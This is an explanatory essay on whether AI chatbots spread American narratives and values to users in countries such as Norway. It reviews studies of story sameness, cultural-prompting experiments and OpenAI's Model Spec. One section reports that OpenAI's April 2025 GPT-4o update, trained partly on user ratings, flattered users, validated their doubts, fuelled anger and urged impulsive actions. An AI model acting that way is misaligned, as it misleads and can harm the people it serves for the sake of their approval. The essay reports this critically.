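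The model softened even stories about war to fit this pattern. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, where they paint murals and hold vigils until a peace agreement lets them go home. In the Israeli stories, the war mostly stayed in the background, and neighbours overcame their differences through friendship or a festival.

Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the plot is American. They compare it to the sentimental television movies of the American producer Hallmark, and cite a *New York Times* analysis which found that 40 per cent of 424 Hallmark films had the heroine return to the small town where she grew up. They also point out that Askeladden, the hero of Norway's best-known folktales, instead leaves home, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

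The resemblance to Hallmark is suggestive, but the generated stories have almost no romance, which is central to a Hallmark plot. The prompt could also have produced the pattern. Someone who asks for "a Norwegian story" seems to want something recognisably Norwegian, and a plot about reviving local traditions easily provides that. Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. The University of Bergen lists Jessica Witte as a postdoctoral fellow on Rettberg's project who is developing computational methods to study how models construct narratives, which might help answer that question.

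The study also doesn't test what happens when a Norwegian asks for a story in Norwegian. The researchers had put "potential" in the prompt because the model otherwise tended to summarise existing novels. When they later tried leaving the word out, the stories usually came in each country's own language, but they kept the word, partly because English was easier to analyse. All the Norwegian stories are therefore in English. The researchers read the stories for four countries closely and sampled many others, so the claim about all 236 countries rests partly on word counts and samples. They had no human stories written to the same prompts, and people given such a bare instruction might also repeat themselves.

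Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) make that kind of comparison, though for different prompts, in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, and short stories people had written in response, and gave the same prompts to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Human readers saw one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When a model had written the first story and the choice was between a different model's story and a person's, readers chose the model's 91 per cent of the time. Even when a person had written the first story, readers usually found a model's story closer than another person's, although this result is based on only 11 comparisons.

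The researchers used an automatic measure to extend the comparison to all ten models. By this measure, a person's story was closer to another person's only 31 per cent of the time, while for most of the models, two stories by the same model were closer to each other 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Telling the models what to avoid and making their word choices more random hardly helped. Earlier studies described in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) had similar results. Xu and colleagues found that models kept repeating plot elements that human writers rarely reproduced, and Walsh and colleagues found that GPT's poems were much more uniform than human ones.

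Rettberg and Wigers were therefore probably right that models' stories are unusually alike, and the problem goes well beyond gpt-4o-mini and one odd prompt. The American origin of the plot is much less certain, because Thennal D K and Hatzel used prompts from an English-language forum and did not compare national storytelling traditions. Stories by Kimi, a Chinese model, were somewhat more varied than those of the other large models but still much more alike than people's. Kimi could have picked up American plots from English texts, but the sameness could also come from the way developers train models to write, whatever stories the models first learned from.

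## What models learn from users and users from models

Rettberg predicted that people's ratings would teach ChatGPT the values of their own countries, and perhaps of much smaller groups. That would require OpenAI to collect ratings, link them to groups of users and turn them into training data. The ratings would also have to reflect users' values, but a thumbs up may only mean that an answer was pleasant to read.

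### The update that flattered people

In spring 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings a bigger part in training an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update, fully released on 25 April, flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 28 April the company began restoring the previous version.

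As with InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to produce high-scoring answers. The score combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal matters because the signals can conflict. If a user's business plan has a serious flaw, an answer that points it out should score well for correctness but may annoy the user. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

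That was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so ratings may not explain the whole effect. But users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group tried it before launch and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' reactions.

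Rettberg was therefore right that users' ratings would affect the model, but the ratings seem to have trained it to please people rather than to adopt their values. People in Oslo and Ohio may both like being told their ideas are brilliant, and ratings that reward such answers would push ChatGPT the same way in both places. Ratings are also hard to interpret. A Norwegian who gives a thumbs down to an answer about parental leave might object to an American assumption in it, or might just find it too long.

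Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the update mentions sorting ratings by country. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. It was "exploring" ways to collect broader, democratic feedback, which it hoped would help ChatGPT reflect cultural values around the world. More than two years after Rettberg's essay, OpenAI still described this kind of cultural tuning as a plan.

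Deena Larsen's objection that ChatGPT's users are self-selected still applies. Their number grew from a million to 500 million, but a larger group can still be unrepresentative. Rettberg's suggested weighting works only if the Norwegians who rate answers resemble those who don't, and if OpenAI can tell who is Norwegian. A user's location isn't enough to establish that, since a Polish nurse working in Bergen also connects from Norway.

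Rettberg's other suggestion was to "just make it individualised". This avoids the sampling problem because each answer then has to suit only the person who asked.

### Adapting answers without retraining

ChatGPT can adapt to a person without any change to the underlying model. Custom instructions are standing requests that a user writes, and memory carries over details from earlier conversations. Both add text to what the model reads before it answers, and its parameters stay the same. If a user in Bergen tells ChatGPT where she lives, it can take that into account in her later conversations, but her neighbour still gets the default. Retraining on her ratings would affect everyone who uses the new model. (Memory has its own risks. OpenAI found that it sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.)

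Knowing where someone lives may not make a model's answers much closer to local values. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. They used 13 combinations of country and language, and asked each question in four ways. The first version was only the question in the local language. The second began with a statement such as "I am from Egypt." The third asked the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, and the fourth asked how it thought someone from Egypt would answer.

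The researchers measured how far each prompt moved a model towards a country's survey answers:

alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

Here B is the model's answer when the question is in English and names no country, R is its answer to the prompt being tested, and H is the distribution of people's answers in the survey. The distance d runs from 0 to 1, and a positive result means the prompt moved the model closer to the people surveyed.

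| Model | Local language only | "I am from..." | "Answer as if you are from..." | "How would someone from... answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Of the four prompts, "I am from" is the closest to what happens when ChatGPT remembers a user's country. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the original distance of 0.343 by only about 2 per cent, while asking for a prediction reduced it by about 21 per cent. GPT-5.4 evidently had information about national differences that it hardly used when someone only mentioned where they were from.

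These percentages understate how well the models did. The researchers compared a single answer with the whole spread of a country's answers, so part of the distance was unavoidable, because no single answer can match a country that is evenly split on a question. They also collected only one answer for each combination of model, question, country and prompt, so the smallest differences in the table may be noise.

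The models did best where national differences are large and well known. They moved furthest on religion, and they gained most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. Questions about trust in institutions and about democracy were harder. When asked for predictions, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 for Great Britain, 0.018 for French-speaking Canada and 0.025 for the United States. The researchers suggest that models handle large contrasts better than fine distinctions between similar countries. Norway was not in the study, but if the researchers are right, Norwegians would gain less than Egyptians.

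A test involving France also suggests that naming a Western country may do little to bring a model's answers closer to that country's. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey about work and personal values and compared the results with national scores for six countries. With no country named, five of the models came closest to the United States. Cultural prompting, which means telling a model which country or culture to answer for, brought seven of the eight closer to the national scores across the six countries combined. But when the prompt named France, all eight were closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5 was 159 points from the French scores and 75 from the American ones.

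France and the United States were the only Western countries in the test, so a model giving broadly Western answers had few countries it could closely match. Luther and Brown also adjusted the scores so that the midpoint of each scale was 50, so the distances probably depend partly on which models and countries they included. The result for France is still striking because it was the same for all eight models.

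### Whose values OpenAI puts first

It is also unclear whether a model should use a person's nationality in this way. Someone who writes "I am from Egypt" has not asked for the average Egyptian's opinion, and may disagree with it. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on when a model should shift its answers towards those in national surveys.

OpenAI addresses part of the question in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) presents a version organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. This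 order does not include a country's population as a separate group.

The new Spec also covers how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. The model should follow relevant social norms, and a user can ask it to take a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that it should not adopt one just because it thinks the user would like to hear it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Under the Spec, OpenAI could still adjust the model's tone or examples for Rettberg's Mac users in Norway, but slanting its answers towards their presumed politics would be hard to justify.

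OpenAI has said that it does not want to impose its own morality. In March 2026 it wrote that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yet OpenAI still decides which rules users can't change. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec is the only source of instructions at the highest level, so a Norwegian user's values count within limits set by an American company. The Spec also only states aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow it yet.

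### A Norwegian AI

Rettberg thought that ratings might give ChatGPT Norwegian values without a Norwegian AI, though she still wanted more countries to train AI on their own data. Her hope for ratings now looks doubtful because OpenAI has reported little about learning national values from them. This strengthens the case for national models, but there is little evidence that they work better.

Luther and Brown write that training models for Sweden and Japan is expensive and has had limited results. The Swedish model, GPT-SW3, was made for the Nordic languages, so it is also relevant to Norway.

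Wedgwood and colleagues tested three models built for particular languages. When asked to predict people's answers, the Arabic model Jais moved away from the survey results in Arab countries, scoring −0.022, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.114. The Hindi model Airavata scored 0.031 for India, compared with GPT-5.4's 0.093, but it moved further than GPT-5.4 when the prompt said only that the user was from India. The Russian model YandexGPT narrowly beat GPT-5.4 when asked to answer as a Russian but did much worse at prediction.

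These scores are a poor test of whether local training gives a model local values. They measure how far a model moves from its English answers, so a model that already gave typically Egyptian answers in English would have little room to improve. The local models were also smaller than the leading ones, and a small model may predict badly whatever texts it learned from. A fairer test would compare models of the same size by how close their answers are to those of local people.

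### Cardamom Town

In her 2024 essay *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, Rettberg considered how models influence users. She had searched in Norwegian for instructions on installing a dryer in Bergen. Most of the results were for gas dryers, which aren't used in Norway, so she concluded that they were machine translations of foreign pages. She was more worried that generative AI would introduce similar mismatches into stories, where they are harder to notice.

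Rettberg's example is *When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town*, a children's book and musical by Thorbjørn Egner that Norwegians and Danes have grown up with since 1955. Three robbers steal food because they are hungry and don't understand that people need to work. They are caught, and a kind police officer and the townspeople reform them. The robbers later save the town from a fire. She writes that the story supports the way Norwegian criminal justice prioritizes rehabilitation over punishment, and contrasts it with Disney films, in which clear villains are punished at the end. Chatbots and search engines might bury stories like Egner's under American ones, which she thinks matters because stories give people templates for how to live.

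For that to change how Norwegians think about crime, models would have to keep producing American plots, those plots would have to replace Norwegian ones, and the replacement would have to change people's views. Rettberg's later study with Wigers partly supports the first step, because the generated stories were very alike, but their American origin is uncertain. The essay offers no evidence for the other two steps. Norwegians may also love Cardamom Town partly because they already favoured rehabilitation, in which case losing the story would change their views less.

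Egner's story is still popular and has inspired a theme park, even though American films reached Norway long before chatbots did. But chatbots may affect people differently from films, because viewers generally know that a Disney film is American, whereas a chatbot's story in fluent Norwegian isn't labelled as American.

A literary scholar at Columbia University replied that spring in *Drowning in a Mechanical Chorus*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The scholar argued that English dominates search results because of the American technology industry's economic power, and pointed out that millions of people "from Moldova to Mumbai" study English to improve their careers. The scholar expected search engines to get better at local results, perhaps by using models trained on Norwegian folk tales and children's stories, but argued that no engineering could make a model fairer than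 the world it represents.

That last claim is too strong. Developers choose which texts to use and how much weight to give them. English made up about twice as large a share of GPT-3's training data as of the web archive that supplied most of it. If developers' choices can make a model less representative than the web, different choices can make one more representative. Rettberg's point about the supply of texts is stronger, because developers can't give more weight to Norwegian stories that nobody has written down.

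The reply also raises a problem that Rettberg's essay did not cover. As machine-generated text spreads online, later models will increasingly learn from the output of earlier ones, and developers can't reliably filter it out. Users would then influence models through the text they publish as well as by rating answers. A Norwegian who publishes an article written with ChatGPT may be adding American habits to the Norwegian text that the next model learns from. The scholar was still optimistic about human creativity and argued that chess became livelier after computers learned to play it.

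### Style, opinions and values

The clearest evidence that models influence users' writing comes from Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who compared what people wrote with and without an AI writing tool. Rettberg and Wigers report that the tool made people's writing more alike and brought Indian participants' writing closer to Western norms. This homogenisation occurred in people's own texts, whereas the study of generated stories looked only at what a model produced.

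The participants' opinions did not necessarily become more Western. People can accept a suggested sentence because it saves time or seems more professional, without agreeing with everything it implies. To find out whether the tool changes opinions, researchers would have to ask people what they think after writing with it and compare their answers with those of people who wrote alone. Any difference might fade within days, so they would need to ask the same people again much later to show a lasting change in values.

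Rettberg and Wigers worry mainly about what happens when many people use such tools for speeches, reports and emails. A culture could lose some of its variety this way even if nobody's opinions changed. A wedding speech in Bergen might follow an American pattern even though the couple and their guests had not changed their views about marriage.

The flattering version of GPT-4o validated what users already thought, so it seems more likely to have hardened their views than to have replaced them with American ones. OpenAI did not report whether it changed anyone's opinions. A Norwegian who used it every day might come to write more like an American while growing more certain of opinions she already held.
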